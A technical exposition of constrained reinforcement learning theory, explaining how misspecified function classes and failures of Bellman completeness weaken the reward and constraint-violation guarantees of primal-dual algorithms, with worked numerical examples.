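# Constraint-violation bounds in reinforcement learning when realizability and Bellman completeness fail

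## Constrained decision problems and the assumptions behind their guarantees

In reinforcement learning, a program called the learner chooses a sequence of actions and adjusts its behaviour to the rewards that follow. The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the process is in some state, the learner picks an action and receives a reward, and the next state depends, usually at random, only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second signal, the utility, whose expected total must reach a threshold b. For example, a delivery robot might earn reward for speed and utility for every step it spends clear of people. Much of the applied literature instead uses a cost that must stay under a budget. The two forms are equivalent if the utility is set to minus the cost.

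Theorists have proved for many algorithms that both the lost reward and the shortfall in utility shrink as the learner gathers data. If the process has few states, a table with one entry per state and action can hold every estimate, and the proofs need few other assumptions. If the set of states is very large or continuous, the learner must pick its estimates from a restricted set of functions, called the function class. Most proofs then assume that this class fits the problem exactly, which is not true of neural networks. How much the misfit weakens a guarantee depends on which kind of fit the proof assumes and how it counts violations.

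### The problem and its value functions

In *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) state the problem in its discounted form. A policy π gives a probability to each action in each state. The reward r and the utility g lie between 0 and 1 at every step, and a discount factor γ below 1 shrinks the weight of later steps. The two value functions are the expected discounted totals from the starting state:

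V_r(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

V_g(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t g(s_t, a_t) ]

V_r(π) and V_g(π) both lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ). The learner must maximise V_r(π) subject to V_g(π) ≥ b, and π* is a policy that solves this problem. The action-value functions Q_r^π(s, a) and Q_g^π(s, a) are the corresponding values when the learner starts in state s, takes action a and then follows π. An episodic version drops the discount and stops after H steps, so values lie between 0 and H.

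The constraint is on an expectation, so a policy with V_g(π) = b is feasible even if it falls short of b in many individual runs.

### Counting lost reward and violations

A learner that collects its own data runs some policy π_k in episode k, and its early policies will usually be poor. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, give the standard measures over K episodes:

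Regret(K) = Σ_k [ V_r(π*) − V_r(π_k) ]

Soft violation(K) = max{ 0, Σ_k [ b − V_g(π_k) ] }

Hard violation(K) = Σ_k max{ 0, b − V_g(π_k) }

Soft violation lets a surplus in one episode offset a shortfall in another. If the learner alternates between policies with V_g = b + 0.1 and V_g = b − 0.1, then after any even number K of episodes its soft violation is zero, while its hard violation is 0.05K. Soft violation never exceeds hard violation, so a bound on hard violation also bounds soft violation, but not the reverse. Soft violation suits a budget that only has to balance in the long run, such as average energy use, but is of little use for harms that later caution cannot undo.

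Regret needs reading together with violation, because a policy that breaks the constraint may earn more than π* and so contribute negative regret.

Even a slowly growing hard violation leaves room for unsafe episodes, and Zhou and colleagues note that their own bounds do not imply safety in each episode of training. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, reach the stricter standard of zero violation in every episode, with regret Õ(√K), for problems with linear structure. (The tilde hides logarithmic factors.)

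A learner that works in a simulator or from a fixed dataset is judged by the policy it returns at the end. Tian, Yang and Szepesvári (2024), in *Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in q_π-realizable Constrained MDPs*, distinguish relaxed feasibility, V_g ≥ b − ε for a target accuracy ε, from strict feasibility, V_g ≥ b. Their algorithm returns a mixture policy, which picks one of the N policies produced in training at random and follows it throughout. The mixture's value is the average of the N policies' values. It can therefore satisfy the constraint even when the last iterate, the final policy in the sequence, does not, because policies above the threshold offset those below it, as they do in soft violation.

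Bounds of this kind often mention "the horizon", which can mean the episode length H, the number of episodes K or the total number of steps HK. The symbol T also varies in meaning. Jin (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, proved a regret bound of Õ(√(d³H³T)) for d features, where T is the number of steps; in terms of episodes, the bound is Õ(H²√(d³K)). *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (2020) also sets T = HK. Tian and colleagues use T for the number of episodes when they survey earlier results, and Ding and colleagues use it for the iterations of their algorithm.

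The difference matters most for the phrase "linear in the horizon". A violation bound that grows like H√K is linear in the episode length: longer episodes cost more, but the average violation per episode still goes to zero as K grows. If the bound grows like K, the guaranteed average stops improving at some fixed level, however long training lasts. Both kinds of growth appear in a result for unconstrained problems by Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*. With d features at every step their regret bound is of order

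H·d·√K + H·√d·ε_BE·K,

where ε_BE measures how badly the function class fits, in a sense made exact below. Both terms are linear in H and only the second is linear in K. Discounted problems have no H, and 1/(1−γ) takes its place as an effective length: about 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

### A price for the constraint

Most of the algorithms with guarantees turn the constraint into a price. The Lagrangian of the problem is

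L(π, λ) = V_r(π) + λ·(V_g(π) − b),

with a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0. For a fixed λ, maximising L over policies is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the single reward r + λg. A primal-dual method alternates two steps. It improves the policy for that combined reward, and then it moves λ by a small step η in the direction of the shortfall:

λ ← the point of [0, U] nearest to λ − η·(V_g(π) − b).

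The multiplier rises after a shortfall and falls after a surplus, and it is capped at U. Practical systems use the same method with costs. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes the common approach, which trains a standard algorithm on the reward minus λ times the cost and adjusts λ by gradient descent in parallel. According to the paper, this approach converges to the optimal policy in the limit of infinite data because CMDPs have no duality gap, meaning that the best value of the Lagrangian problem equals the best value of the constrained one. That equality holds over the set of all policies. Infinite data removes sampling error, but not the error that arises when the function class lacks a needed function.

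The price stays finite only if the constraint leaves some slack. The Slater condition says that some policy π̄ satisfies it with a margin ξ > 0, so that V_g(π̄) ≥ b + ξ; the Slater constant is the largest such margin. The condition bounds the optimal multiplier λ* in a few lines. With no duality gap, the maximum of L(π, λ*) over all policies equals V_r(π*). Since π̄ is one of those policies,

V_r(π*) ≥ V_r(π̄) + λ*·(V_g(π̄) − b) ≥ V_r(π̄) + λ*·ξ,

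and therefore

λ* ≤ (V_r(π*) − V_r(π̄)) / ξ ≤ 1 / ((1−γ)ξ).

When γ = 0.9, the bound is 20 for ξ = 0.5 and 200 for ξ = 0.05. Zhou and colleagues scale the total reward of a run to at most 1 and obtain a bound of 1/ξ instead, so constants from different papers need rescaling before comparison.

Ding and colleagues set the cap at U = 2/((1−γ)ξ), twice the bound on λ*. The factor of two has a purpose. Relaxing the constraint by some amount raises the best attainable reward by at most λ* times that amount, so a price of 2λ* or more charges at least double what a shortfall could earn. They prove that if a policy satisfies

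V_r(π*) − V_r(π) + C·max{0, b − V_g(π)} ≤ δ

for some C ≥ 2λ*, then its shortfall is at most 2δ/C. A cap below λ* would give no such protection, since breaking the constraint could then pay.

### Realizability, from weak to strong

A function class F is realizable when it contains the true object that a proof relies on. In the weakest common version, that object is the optimal value function. For unconstrained problems, Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, write this assumption as Q* ∈ F, where Q* gives the action values of the best policy. In constrained problems, the best feasible policy π* may have to randomise between actions, and neither Q_r nor Q_g alone identifies it. A proof may need both functions for π*, or the optimal value function for the combined reward r + λ*g.

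A stronger version covers the values of all policies. Tian and colleagues work with linear functions. A feature map φ describes each state-action pair by d numbers, and the class consists of all weighted sums ⟨w, φ(s, a)⟩. Their assumption is that every policy π has a weight vector w_π of bounded length with

|Q^π(s, a) − ⟨w_π, φ(s, a)⟩| ≤ ω for all s and a,

and they impose it on Q_r and on Q_g. Here ω is the misspecification error, and ω = 0 means exact realizability. Because the inequality must hold at every state-action pair, a single badly fitted pair that no sensible policy visits can set ω for the whole problem.

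Stronger still is the linear MDP, in which the features describe the transitions themselves. The probability of moving to s′ is P(s′ | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), μ(s′)⟩ for some unknown μ, and the reward is ⟨φ(s, a), θ_r⟩. For any function V of the next state,

r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) = ⟨φ(s, a), θ_r + γ Σ_s′ μ(s′)V(s′)⟩,

which is again linear in the features. Putting the value function of a policy in place of V shows that every policy has linear values. The converse fails: Zanette and colleagues exhibit a process whose policies all have linear values although its transitions are not linear in the features. For a CMDP the utility has to be linear in the features too.

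A linear MDP assumes that the learner is given the right features. Zhou and colleagues drop this requirement and let the learner search a class of candidate feature maps and transition models. They then assume that the class is finite and contains the true transition model, which is also a realizability assumption, but about the transition model.

### Bellman completeness

Realizability would be enough if the learner could observe true values and fit a function to them. Usually it cannot, and it builds its targets from its own earlier estimates. The Bellman update of a function f is

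(Tf)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·E[ max_a′ f(s′, a′) ],

and its version for a fixed policy π replaces the maximum by the average over the actions that π takes in s′. True value functions are the fixed points of these updates. Fitted Q-evaluation, which Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, treat as the prototype of many practical methods, starts from some function in the class and fits each new function to the Bellman update of the last one. The class therefore has to represent every target on the way, and containing the final answer is not enough.

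Bellman completeness is the assumption that Tf ∈ F for every f ∈ F. The inherent Bellman error measures how far a class is from having this property:

ε_BE = sup_{f∈F} inf_{g∈F} ‖g − Tf‖∞,

the distance from the class to the worst update of one of its members. The norm here is the largest error over all states and actions. Zanette and colleagues use this norm in the episodic setting, with a separate class for each step, and take the maximum over steps. Zanette (2023), in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, averages squared errors over the data distribution and takes the root, whereas Chen and Jiang leave out the root. An error of 0.01 in their convention is 0.1 in his.

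A two-state example shows that realizability can hold when Bellman completeness fails. There is one action, the reward is always zero, both states lead to the second state, and γ = 0.9. A single feature has the value 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, so the function class consists of all multiples of (1, 2). The true value function is (0, 0), which is in the class, so realizability holds. But the Bellman update of (1, 2) is (1.8, 1.8), because the next state's estimated value is always 2, and this is not a multiple of (1, 2). The multiple with the smallest maximum error is (1.2, 2.4), which is off by 0.6 in both states.

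If the data contain both states equally often, a least-squares fit to (1.8, 1.8) has weight 1.08. Each further round multiplies the weight by 1.08, so the estimates grow without limit while the true value stays at zero. A similar construction underlies a 1996 theorem of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, restated by Jiang and Xie, that fitted evaluation can diverge even with infinite data, exact optimisation and a one-dimensional linear class that contains the true value function. With data from the second state alone, the multiplier is 0.9 and the estimates shrink to the correct answer. They diverge once more than a third of the data come from the first state.

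The size of ε_BE in this example depends on how large the weights may be. The error for the function with weight θ is 0.6·|θ|, so the supremum over all real θ is infinite. Zanette and colleagues avoid this by allowing only functions with bounded values. If the weights must lie between −1 and 1, the best-fitting weight of 1.2 is not allowed, so the nearest allowed function is (1, 2) itself and the error is 0.8.

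The class containing only (0, 0) is complete, because the update of (0, 0) is (0, 0). Adding the multiples of (1, 2) destroys completeness, and adding all remaining functions on the two states restores it. Chen and Jiang point out that adding functions never breaks realizability, whereas *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that even one extra function may break completeness. This makes the usual remedy for a poor fit, a larger neural network, unreliable. A larger network brings the class closer to any given target, but the class must then represent the updates of more functions, so ε_BE may rise. Jiang and Xie give this as one reason why choosing a model is so hard when learning from fixed data, where a lack of completeness can make the amount of data needed exponentially large.

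For a finite class, completeness implies that the optimal value function Q* is realizable, because each update shrinks the distance to Q* by the factor γ, and a sequence within a finite set can only keep doing this if it reaches Q*. Completeness does not imply that every policy's value function is in the class, nor does the converse hold, and Zanette and colleagues give counterexamples to both implications. Linear MDPs satisfy both conditions, but so do some other MDPs, although *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) describes linear MDPs as the intersection of the two conditions. For example, with a constant feature, a constant reward and arbitrary transitions, every policy has a constant value and every update of a constant is constant, so both conditions hold. Yet the transitions are linear in the feature only if all state-action pairs lead to the same distribution over next states.

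Definitions of linear Bellman completeness also differ in what they require of the weights. *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (Wu, Sekhari and colleagues, 2024) shows that completeness covers linear MDPs and, for a convex subset of linear functions, the linear-quadratic regulator. It also shows that a common extra condition, that an update must not lengthen the weight vector, can fail even in tabular problems. Suppose S states all lead to one final state, where the reward is 1. The value function at the final state has a weight vector of length 1. After one update, all S states have value 1, and the weight vector has length √S. Some theorems that assume "linear Bellman completeness" include this extra condition, so they exclude some problems that are linear Bellman complete.

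### What a constraint adds

In an unconstrained problem, the assumptions need to hold only for the reward r. In a CMDP they must also hold for the utility g, and many proofs need them for the combined reward r + λg at every multiplier λ the algorithm might use. Zhou and colleagues define a composite value function V_r + λV_g for this purpose, and the saddle-point analysis in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) also uses the value function of the combined reward. Since λ can take any value between 0 and U, this gives a continuous family of problems that share one function class.

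For linear classes the extension costs little. If Q_r^π and Q_g^π are weighted sums of the same features, so is Q_r^π + λQ_g^π, which is exactly the value of π for the combined reward. Completeness carries over too. Writing T_λ for the Bellman update with reward r + λg and T_0 for the update with r alone,

T_λ f = T_0 f + λg.

If the class of all linear functions is complete for the reward and contains g, both terms on the right are linear, and so is their sum. If the weight vectors for reward and utility are limited to length B, however, their combination can be as long as (1+λ)B, so the class must allow lengths up to (1+U)B to cover λ = U.

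The argument uses closure under sums, which networks of a fixed size generally lack. In *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018) study the set of functions that one architecture can compute as its weights vary. They prove that this set is not convex unless the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit, is a polynomial. The usual activation functions are not polynomials. Because the set is closed under scaling, it would be convex if it were also closed under sums, so closure under sums must fail.

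For example, suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and one hidden unit with the ReLU activation max(0, x). Depending on its weights, it can represent max(0, x) or max(0, −x). If the first is the value function for reward and the second is the value function for utility, each is exactly realizable. At λ = 1 the combined value is |x|, which falls and then rises. The output of a network with one hidden unit cannot do both, so the combined value is not realizable, and the network can do no better than the constant 1/2, which has an error of 0.5.

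Petersen and colleagues show that the function classes of larger networks with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh units are not even approximately convex. For any tolerance, some weighted average of functions in the class lies farther than that tolerance from every member. Their result allows the weights to grow without limit, and with bounded weights this distance is finite. The result also concerns the worst functions in the class, and weighted averages of the reward and utility value functions in a particular problem may lie much closer to the class.

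An algorithm can avoid part of the difficulty by estimating the two signals separately. Tian and colleagues fit Q_r and Q_g by separate regressions and then form Q_r + λQ_g, so the function class doesn't have to contain the sum. If each has a representation error of at most ω, the combination has an error of at most (1+λ)ω, which is 0.41 when ω = 0.01 and λ = 40. The same approach would work with two neural networks, whereas a single network trained on r + λg has to represent the combination itself as λ changes.

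Estimating reward and utility separately helps only in evaluating a given policy. The Bellman update for the best policy takes a maximum over actions, and the maximum of a sum can differ from the sum of the separate maxima. For example, if one action has reward 1 and utility 0 and another has reward 0 and utility 1, the separate maxima add up to 2, but at λ = 1 each action has a combined value of only 1. An algorithm that plans directly for the best policy at each λ therefore needs a function class that handles the combined problem.

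Zhou and colleagues avoid the closure requirement by assuming a realizable transition model. Reward and utility share the same transitions, so a correct model yields both value functions and every combination of them, whatever the shape of the model class. When the model is wrong, the same error distorts the estimates of both the reward and the constraint violation.

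## Guarantees with a simulator: how a value error reaches both reward and violation

A simulator is a program that takes a state and an action and samples a next state from the same distribution as the real process. A learner with a simulator can collect data wherever it needs to, so it has no exploration problem, and violations during training harm no one. Sampling error and the error of the function class remain, and more queries reduce only the sampling error.

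A simulator can be a generative model, which lets the learner query any state-action pair, or a local-access simulator, which can restart only from states the learner has already visited. A guarantee that needs only local access is stronger because it assumes less.

### Two players and one shared error

Suppose a primal-dual method runs for N iterations. In iteration k, it has a policy π_k and a multiplier λ_k, and it estimates Q_r and Q_g for π_k, each to within e at every state and action. The bound e covers both sampling error and approximation error, and the argument below doesn't depend on how much comes from each.

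The proof treats the method as a game in which one player chooses policies to raise the Lagrangian and the other chooses multipliers to lower it. Each player's regret, as in online learning, is how much worse it did than the best single choice in hindsight.

The policy player works with the combined reward r + λ_k g. Its action values are Q_k = Q_r + λ_k Q_g, and its estimate Q̂_k is off by at most (1+λ_k)e, hence by at most (1+U)e. A standard identity, the performance difference lemma, expresses the gap between two policies through the action values of one of them:

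V_k(π*) − V_k(π_k) = (1/(1−γ)) · E_s[ Σ_a (π*(a|s) − π_k(a|s)) · Q_k(s, a) ],

where V_k = V_r + λ_k V_g and the average runs over the states that π* visits. Replacing Q_k by its estimate changes the right-hand side by at most 2(1+U)e/(1−γ), because the action probabilities of two policies in one state differ by at most 2 in total.

The policy update is

π_{k+1}(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) · exp(η₁ · Q̂_k(s, a)),

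which shifts probability towards actions with high estimated value. In each state this is the exponential-weights rule of online learning. If the payoffs lie between 0 and M and there are A actions, the rule's average regret is at most M·√(2 ln A / N). Here M = (1+U)/(1−γ). Together the two bounds give

(1/N) Σ_k [ V_k(π*) − V_k(π_k) ] ≤ 2(1+U)e/(1−γ) + (1+U)√(2 ln A) / ((1−γ)²√N).

Since π* satisfies the constraint, V_g(π*) ≥ b, so the inequality still holds with b in place of V_g(π*) on the left.

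The multiplier player moves λ_k by η times the estimated shortfall and stays inside [0, U]. Take any fixed λ in that interval. Projection onto an interval never increases the distance to a point inside it, so

(λ_{k+1} − λ)² ≤ (λ_k − λ)² − 2η(λ_k − λ)(V̂_g(π_k) − b) + η²/(1−γ)².

When these inequalities are summed over k, the squared distances cancel except for the first, which is at most U², and the last, which can only help. With the step size η = U(1−γ)/√N the result is

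(1/N) Σ_k (λ_k − λ)(V̂_g(π_k) − b) ≤ U/((1−γ)√N).

Replacing the estimate V̂_g by the true V_g costs at most another Ue.

Now add the two players' bounds. The terms that contain λ_k cancel, and only the fixed λ survives. Let π̄ be the mixture policy, whose values are the averages of the values of the π_k. For every λ between 0 and U,

V_r(π*) − V_r(π̄) + λ·(b − V_g(π̄)) ≤ δ,

where δ = 3(1+U)e/(1−γ) + (1+U)(√(2 ln A) + 1) / ((1−γ)²√N).

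Setting λ = 0 shows that the reward gap is at most δ. If the mixture falls short of the threshold, setting λ = U shows that the reward gap plus U times the violation is at most δ.

More iterations shrink the second part of δ but not the first. For γ = 0.9 and ξ = 1, the cap U = 2/((1−γ)ξ) is 20, and the first part is 630e, where e is the value error. An error of 0.001 therefore contributes 0.63 to δ, while values can be at most 10.

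### From the combined bound to a violation bound

The combined bound alone does not limit the violation, because a policy that breaks the constraint can have a negative reward gap, which could offset a large violation. The optimal multiplier λ* limits how negative the gap can be.

The lemma is as follows. Suppose U > λ* and

V_r(π*) − V_r(π) + U·max{0, b − V_g(π)} ≤ δ.

Then max{0, b − V_g(π)} ≤ δ/(U − λ*).

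For the proof, write x for the violation max{0, b − V_g(π)}. There is no duality gap, so the largest value of the Lagrangian at λ* is V_r(π*). The policy π cannot exceed it:

V_r(π) + λ*·(V_g(π) − b) ≤ V_r(π*).

Rearranging gives V_r(π*) − V_r(π) ≥ −λ*x, so the violating policy's reward can exceed that of π* by at most λ* per unit of shortfall. Substituting this into the assumption gives (U − λ*)x ≤ δ, and dividing by U − λ* completes the proof. The same inequality holds for a mixture policy because it holds for every policy in the mixture, and averaging both sides over the mixture preserves it.

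Ding and colleagues' rule from the previous section is the special case U ≥ 2λ*. Their cap is U = 2/((1−γ)ξ), so U − λ* is at least 1/((1−γ)ξ). The violation bound is therefore (1−γ)ξ times the reward bound, and this factor is at most 1.

Raising the cap U gives little more protection against violation. The error part of δ is proportional to 1+U, so its contribution to the violation is proportional to (1+U)/(U − λ*). If λ* = 10, this ratio is 2.1 at U = 20 and only falls toward 1 as U grows without limit. But the bound on the reward gap grows in proportion to 1+U.

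### Estimating values from rollouts

Tian and colleagues work out how large e is for their algorithm, Confident-NPG-CMDP, when the function class does not fit. The algorithm uses local access and linear functions of d features. As in the previous section, they assume that the values of every policy are linear up to an error ω, with weight vectors of length at most B.

The algorithm estimates values from rollouts. It restarts the simulator at a chosen state-action pair, follows the policy for roughly 1/(1−γ) steps times a logarithmic factor, and records the discounted total. The average of many totals approaches the true action value. A large part of the simulator's benefit is that the algorithm never has to fit a function to a Bellman update of an earlier estimate, so the function class need not be Bellman complete and ε_BE does not appear in the guarantee.

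Rollouts from every pair would be impossible with infinitely many states. The algorithm therefore runs them only from a short list of pairs, the core set, and extends the results to other pairs by least squares. Let φ_i be the features of the i-th core pair and define the matrix

M = Σ_i φ_i φ_iᵀ + αI,

where α is a small positive constant. The quantity √(φᵀM⁻¹φ) measures how far a pair with features φ lies outside the directions that the core set already covers. If it is at most 1, the pair counts as covered, and a state counts as covered when all its actions do.

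The learner builds the core set as it goes, beginning with the actions available in the starting state. Whenever a rollout reaches a state with an uncovered action, the learner stops, adds that state-action pair to the core set and collects the missing data. The core set never holds more than d̃ = 4d·ln(1 + 4/α) pairs, regardless of the number of states, so there are few such interruptions.

The factor √d comes from the least-squares step. At each core pair, the rollout average differs from the best linear fit by at most ω + σ, where σ is the sampling error. The estimate at another pair is a weighted sum of the core averages, and the errors enter with the same weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute weights add up to at most √d̃ for a covered pair. The total error at a covered pair is therefore at most

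e = ω + √α·B + (ω + σ)·√d̃.

As an example that ignores α, suppose the core set consists of d pairs whose feature vectors are the d coordinate directions. Another pair, whose features all equal 1/√d, has a feature vector of length 1, so it is covered and the learner never runs a rollout there. If the true value at each core pair is ω above the linear fit, the estimate at this other pair exceeds the linear fit by d·ω/√d = √d·ω. The true value there may lie ω below the fit, which makes the total error (1+√d)ω, or 11ω with 100 features.

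More rollouts reduce σ but not ω, because every rollout from the same state-action pair has the same systematic error. Lower bounds show that removing √d can take exponentially many queries, even with a better estimator.

Two complications affect the constants. First, the estimates are reliable only in covered states. The rollouts the algorithm keeps never left those states, so the policy leaves them with small probability, and its actions elsewhere hardly change its value. Accounting for this raises the factor of 3 in δ to 5.

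Second, collecting fresh rollouts in every iteration would take too many simulator queries. The exponential update changes the policy slowly, so the algorithm reuses old rollouts for several iterations and reweights each one by how much more or less likely the new policy is to take the same actions. The reweighted averages are unbiased except for the error from cutting each rollout short. Tian and colleagues calculate that this reduces the number of queries from order 1/ε⁴ to order 1/ε³.

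### A floor that more queries do not lower

Inserting e into the two-player bound gives Theorem 1 of Tian and colleagues. With high probability, the mixture policy satisfies

V_r(π*) − V_r(π̄) ≤ Õ( √d·ω / ((1−γ)²ξ) ) + ε,

b − V_g(π̄) ≤ Õ( √d·ω / ((1−γ)²ξ) ) + ε.

The algorithm needs at most Õ(d² / ((1−γ)¹¹ξ³ε³)) queries. The reward and violation bounds are equal because the proof drops the factor (1−γ)ξ from the violation bound.

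In the coefficient of ω, √d comes from the core set, 1/(1−γ) comes from the performance difference lemma, and the remaining 1/((1−γ)ξ) comes from 1+U. The term 1+U appears because the learner multiplies its error in the utility by a dual variable that can be as large as U.

For γ = 0.9, ξ = 1 and d = 100, the expression √d·ω/((1−γ)²ξ) equals 1,000ω. The explicit form in the appendix, 5(1+U)(1+√d̃)ω/(1−γ), equals 11,550ω even if d̃ is only as large as d. For a misfit of 0.0001, which is 0.001% of the largest possible value, this explicit bound allows a reward gap and a violation of about 1.2 each.

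The ω term sets a fixed bound on the quality of the returned policy and does not grow during training. However, if the policy violates the constraint by some amount in each run, the violations add up for as long as someone uses it.

A small slack ξ raises the error floor. When the slack is much smaller than the target error ε, Tian and colleagues suggest setting ξ = ε in the learner's parameters, so that the query bound no longer depends on the true slack. But this turns the ω term into √d·ω/((1−γ)²ε), which grows as ε shrinks. The sum of this term and ε is smallest when ε is about d^(1/4)·√ω/(1−γ). The guaranteed error is then proportional to √ω instead of ω, which is much worse for small ω. In the example with ω = 0.0001, the sum is about 0.63, compared with a floor of 0.1 for ξ = 1, leaving constants out of both.

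The algorithm also needs the value of ξ. Tian and colleagues propose estimating it beforehand by maximising the utility alone, an unconstrained problem. That estimate uses the same features, so ω affects it as well.

### Constraint tightening and the largest tolerable misfit

Theorem 1 permits a small violation even when ω = 0. To rule it out, the learner can use constraint tightening, which means aiming for a stricter threshold b′ = b + Δ. If it misses b′ by no more than Δ, it still meets b. Tightening reduces reward and limits how large ω can be.

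Duality bounds the reward lost by tightening the constraint. Let λ* now be the optimal multiplier of the tightened problem. The best policy for that problem earns at least the Lagrangian value of π* at λ*, and π* misses the new threshold by at most Δ. Tightening therefore reduces the optimal reward by at most λ*Δ.

It also reduces the slack from ξ to ξ − Δ. If Δ is at most ξ/2, the multiplier is at most 2/((1−γ)ξ), and Tian and colleagues double the cap to U = 4/((1−γ)ξ). They choose

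Δ = ε(1−γ)ξ/8,

so that the price of tightening is at most ε/4.

The algorithm then solves the tightened problem with some error ε̄, as in Theorem 1, and the returned policy satisfies V_g(π̄) ≥ b + Δ − ε̄. It meets the original constraint if ε̄ ≤ Δ. The sampling part of ε̄ can be made as small as necessary with more queries. The part due to ω cannot, so the theorem has to assume that it is small enough from the start. Theorem 2 guarantees a reward gap of at most ε and zero violation if

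ω ≤ ε·ξ²·(1−γ)³ / (1 + √d̃),

apart from constants.

With γ = 0.9, ξ = 1, d = 100 and ε = 0.1, and with d̃ replaced by d, the right-hand side is 0.1 × 0.001 / 11, or about 9 × 10⁻⁶. Values go up to 10, so the linear functions must match the true values of every policy, at every state-action pair, to roughly one part in a million of the range. Reducing the slack to ξ = 0.1 makes the limit 100 times smaller.

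These figures leave out constants and logarithms. The appendix requires

ω ≤ Δ(1−γ) / (70(1+U)(1+√d̃)),

which comes to about 4 in a billion with d̃ = d, and less than one in a billion with the actual bound on the size of the core set. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds numbers near 10 with errors of up to about 5 in ten million, so the theorem as proved asks for a better fit than such a program can even store.

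The condition is sufficient, not necessary. A learner with a larger ω may still return a feasible policy, and the guarantee weakens gradually, because the violation can never exceed ε̄ − Δ. One can also read the inequality in the other direction. For a given ω, it determines the smallest reward gap that the theorem can guarantee together with zero violation:

ε ≈ (1 + √d)·ω / (ξ²(1−γ)³).

In the example this is 11,000ω. At ω = 0.001 it equals 11, which exceeds the largest possible value of 10, so the theorem gives no guarantee on reward.

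The condition on ω is strict partly because the proof takes the same shortcut as in Theorem 1. The violation lemma bounds the shortfall in the tightened problem by δ/(U − λ*), which is at most (1−γ)ξδ/2 with the doubled cap. For the chosen Δ, this is small enough whenever δ ≤ ε/4, which also keeps the reward gap at most ε/2. The published proof instead requires δ itself to be below Δ, which is smaller than ε/4 by the factor (1−γ)ξ/2. Keeping this factor in the violation bound would relax the condition on ω to the order of ε·ξ·(1−γ)²/√d. The limit in the example would rise tenfold, from about 9 in a million to about 9 in 100,000, which is still demanding.

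### Linear transitions and a generative model

*Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) obtains better rates under the stronger assumptions of an exactly linear CMDP and a generative model. The first half of its proof works with any source of error, so it is still useful when the function class is misspecified.

That first half treats the learner's tools as black boxes. A solver receives the combined reward r + λg and returns a policy whose value is within (1+λ)f of the best. A separate evaluator estimates that policy's utility to within f. The evaluator is necessary because the multiplier update uses the utility alone, and an accurate combined value does not imply an accurate utility. The solver may overestimate the utility and underestimate the reward by amounts that cancel in the sum.

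Liu and colleagues then loosen the threshold to b′ = b − 2f when they allow small violations. They prove a reward gap of at most 4f and a violation of at most 6f. Neither bound contains ξ, although the cap on the multiplier still does. The reason is visible in one line. Combining the solver's and the evaluator's errors gives

V_r(π*) − V_r(π_k) ≤ λ_k·(V̂_g(π_k) − b + 2f) + f.

The multiplier λ_k scales an error of 2f, and in the proof of Tian and colleagues an error of this kind leads to the factor 1+U. But −b + 2f equals −b′, so if the multiplier player works with the loosened threshold b′, its regret bound covers the whole product and only the last f remains. The learner then accepts a small, known shift in the constraint instead of an error scaled by a large multiplier.

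To get zero violation, they tighten the threshold to b + 4f. The reward gap is then at most 16f/((1−γ)ξ), provided that f ≤ ξ/6. Their tightening depends on the error f, whereas Tian and colleagues' depends on the target accuracy ε.

The constants in both results are somewhat optimistic. The proof applies the violation lemma to estimated values, although the lemma concerns true values. Repeating the relaxed case with true values gives a reward gap of 2f and a violation of at most 8f. In the strict case, the proof also uses the multiplier bound for the original threshold, but the bound for the tightened problem stays below the cap only if f < ξ/12. These corrections don't change the dependence on f, ξ or γ.

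The second half of the paper assumes an exactly linear CMDP. The learner can query any state-action pair, so it computes a core set in advance and then runs a form of value iteration that fits linear functions to Bellman updates. Linear CMDPs are Bellman complete, so these fits add no approximation error and f is purely sampling error. If small violations are acceptable, the algorithm needs Õ(d²/((1−γ)⁴ε²)) samples, which matches the known lower bound for unconstrained linear problems up to one factor of 1/(1−γ). Zero violation requires Õ(d²/((1−γ)⁶ξ²ε²)) samples because f must fall to about (1−γ)ξε.

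Zero violation unavoidably requires more samples than small violation, even without function approximation. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) proves that a problem with S states and A actions requires on the order of SA/((1−γ)⁵ξ²ε²) samples for zero violation, while Õ(SA/((1−γ)³ε²)) are enough if small violations are allowed. A tabular learner can reach the higher accuracy that zero violation requires by collecting more data. With a misspecified function class, more data cannot remove part of the error, so the same accuracy requirement limits how large ω can be.

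The black-box theorem also gives bounds for the case where f contains such an error. Suppose the solver uses the policy update and rollout estimates described earlier, with enough iterations and rollouts to make all other errors negligible. The solver's error f is then about 2(1+√d)ω/(1−γ). The reward gap and the violation would both be of order √d·ω/(1−γ), with no dependence on ξ. For zero violation, the reward gap would be of order √d·ω/((1−γ)²ξ). Each bound is better than the corresponding one from Tian and colleagues by a factor of (1−γ)ξ.

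To get this improvement, the learner needs the value of f before it sets the threshold. It can calculate a bound on the sampling error from the number of samples. It usually cannot calculate ω, which is a maximum over all policies and all state-action pairs, including pairs it has no data on. If the learner assumes too small an ω, it tightens the threshold too little and may return a policy that violates the constraint. If it assumes too large an ω, it earns less reward, and once the assumed ω exceeds some fraction of ξ, no feasible policy remains.

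The solver that Liu and colleagues actually analyse fits functions to Bellman updates, so its error would depend on ε_BE as well as on how well the class represents true values. Their core set would not avoid the √d factor either, because by the same Cauchy–Schwarz step it can multiply a misfit by up to √(2d).

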